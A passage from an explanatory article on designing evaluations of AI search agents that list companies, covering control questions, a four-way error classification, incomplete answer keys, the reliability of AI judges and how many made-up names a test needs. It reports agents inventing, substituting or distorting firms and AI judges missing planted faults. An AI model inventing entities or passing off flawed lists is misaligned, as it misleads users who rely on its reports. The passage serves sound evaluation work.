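| 40 | 32 (80%) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Only the share excluded changes down a column, and only the number requested changes along a row. The eight remaining firms must come from the same band in every row, or the bottom row would also have the most obscure targets. A long list of names might itself distract an agent, so the evaluator could add irrelevant names, such as those of furniture removers, to the shorter lists until all are the same length.

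The same model should run every request with search on and off, and with and without the line "If fewer firms qualify, list only those." This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 36, combinations. With four bands and ten groups of firms per band for each row of the table, the test needs 1,440 runs.

That is a lot of work but not impractical. For *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) collected 1,600 runs from 16 models in about 1,037 hours of total running time. Repeating some of the runs would show how much an agent's answers vary by chance.

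The lists need two kinds of control. Fictitious controls are questions about made-up hauliers, mixed with the same questions about real hauliers from each band. The evaluator should check the made-up names against the register, because a search engine can miss a real firm with the same name. The other control is a request that nothing matches, such as one for refrigerated hauliers with more than 100 lorries in a town that has refrigerated hauliers but none that large. The register must record fleet sizes, or the evaluator can't be sure the correct answer is none.

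### Scoring the four errors separately

A scorer can sort each row by working through four checks:

1. Does an outside record contain the firm? If a complete record rules it out, the row is a fabrication. If the records don't settle the matter, it is unverifiable.
2. Is it the firm the agent was looking for? If not, the row is a substitution.
3. Are the details correct? If not, the row is a distortion.
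4. Does the firm meet every condition, including the exclusions? If not, it is real but ineligible.

A row can fail several checks, so the scorer should record every failure but count the row only under the first. For the second check, the scorer needs the agent's search log unless the request named the firm. Recall and abstention need separate scores, since an agent can avoid all four errors by returning nothing.

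Suppose two agents answer the distributor's original request for 15 firms, when nine qualify.

| Measure | Cautious agent | Prolific agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 8 |
| Fabricated | 0 | 3 |
| Substituted | 0 | 1 |
| Distorted | 0 | 1 |
| Real but ineligible | 1 | 2 |
| Forced slots left empty | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Recall | 56% | 89% |
| Precision | 83% | 53% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Score with no penalty | 5 | 8 |
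| Score with a penalty of 1 per wrong row | 4 | 1 |

The prolific agent wins if only correct rows count, and the cautious one wins if each wrong row costs a point. They change places where the scores are equal:

5 − L = 8 − 7L, so L = 0.5

Under the penalty rule described earlier, a half-point penalty suits someone who wants only rows with at least a one-in-three chance of being right. The two agents have the same F1 score, so F1 does not show this choice.

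Giving every error the same penalty is also too crude, because the distributor might spot a trailer builder in seconds but spend an hour trying to trace an invented firm. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of errors of each type, so that readers can decide how heavily to weight each one.

### When the answer key is incomplete

A real firm counts as wrong if the answer key omits it. Suppose an agent returns 11 real, qualifying hauliers, but only eight are in the key. Its measured precision is 8/11, or 73%, when it should be 100%.

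An incomplete answer key matters most for obscure subjects because whoever compiled it also had trouble finding them. If the key contains 95% of well-known firms and 60% of obscure ones, an agent that makes no mistakes could appear to be wrong on about 5% of the well-known firms it lists and 40% of the obscure ones. Gaps in the key alone could therefore make agents appear to invent more entities when the subject is obscure.

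An incomplete reference list can make an agent look much less accurate than it is. In the supplier search by Qi and colleagues, precision would be 17% if every company missing from the reference list counted as an error, but many of those companies may be real suppliers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a review of 1,302 web-agent runs that found a similar problem, with rule-based scoring undercounting successes.

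Testers should check every answer outside the key against other records, add the confirmed ones to the key, and score all the agents again. Single-answer tests need the same check. For 29.2% of the LoHoSearch questions, reviewers searched for a second correct answer and found none, but couldn't completely rule one out.

Another approach, used in *LongSearchEval*, needs no answer key. It checks each answer against the pages the agent cites and puts it in a separate "unverifiable" class if those pages won't open. Counting unverifiable answers as wrong gives a model's lowest possible score, and counting them as right gives its highest. GPT-6.1-Sol, the best of the 16 models, scored between 68.8 and 75.4 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 38.5 and 50.2. This method can credit an obscure find that nobody expected, but it can't measure how many firms the agent missed. It would also accept an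 invented firm if the cited page was false.

### Can an AI judge do the marking?

People can't easily check thousands of rows, so most of these tests use an AI model as the judge. These judges seem fairly reliable on narrow questions. In *LongSearchEval*, the judge agreed with a human reviewer on 94.5% of 946 answers. A second reviewer agreed with the first on 93.0% of a smaller set, so the judge agreed with the first reviewer about as often as another person did.

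Model judges do much worse on broader questions. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took research agents' search paths and reports, planted one fault in a copy of each, and had 14 models score both versions. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher. The best success rates were 45.7% for reasoning faults, 54.5% for tool-use faults and 47.5% for report faults.

A tie counted as a failure, so these figures aren't worse than chance. A judge that gave both versions 7 out of 10 had missed the fault but hadn't preferred the faulty version. Scoring smaller pieces raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reports from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. A correct final answer may also hide faults in how the agent reached it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a finding by Mohammadi that judges caught only 45% of the faults in the search path when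 the final answer was correct.

The evaluator should therefore ask a judge whether a particular page describes a particular firm as a refrigerated carrier, rather than how good a list of hauliers is.

Even a good judge can distort a low error rate. In HalluLens, the judge disagreed with people about 5% of the time, while the best model's measured rate on made-up businesses, events and products was only 2.3%. For fabricated firms,

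measured rate = true rate × share of inventions caught + (1 − true rate) × share of real firms wrongly flagged

Suppose 2% of the firms an agent lists are invented, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of real firms. The measured rate of invention is 1.8% + 4.9%, or 6.7%. If the judge wrongly flags 15% of real obscure firms because it finds little about them, the measured rate for obscure firms rises to 16.5%. The agent would seem to invent far more on obscure subjects, although only the judge's error rate had changed. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions in every band, including rows it accepted.

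### How many made-up names are enough?

Two of the systems tested by Gibba and colleagues made no errors on 24 made-up companies, but as noted earlier, their true error rate could still be about 12%. That limit comes from a short calculation. If a system wrongly accepts a share p of made-up names, its chance of making no errors on 24 independent names is (1 − p)²⁴. Setting that chance to 5% gives

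p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117

The table gives the same limit for larger tests.

| Made-up names, with no errors | True error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of names gives nearly the same answer. The names have to be different, because asking about one name 24 times mainly shows how a system treats that name. They should also resemble the names users will ask about, since HalluLens found large differences between kinds of name.

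Comparing two agents takes even more names. If each agent gets a separate set, an evaluator needs about 430 names per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Reporting each frequency band separately would require that many names per agent in every band.
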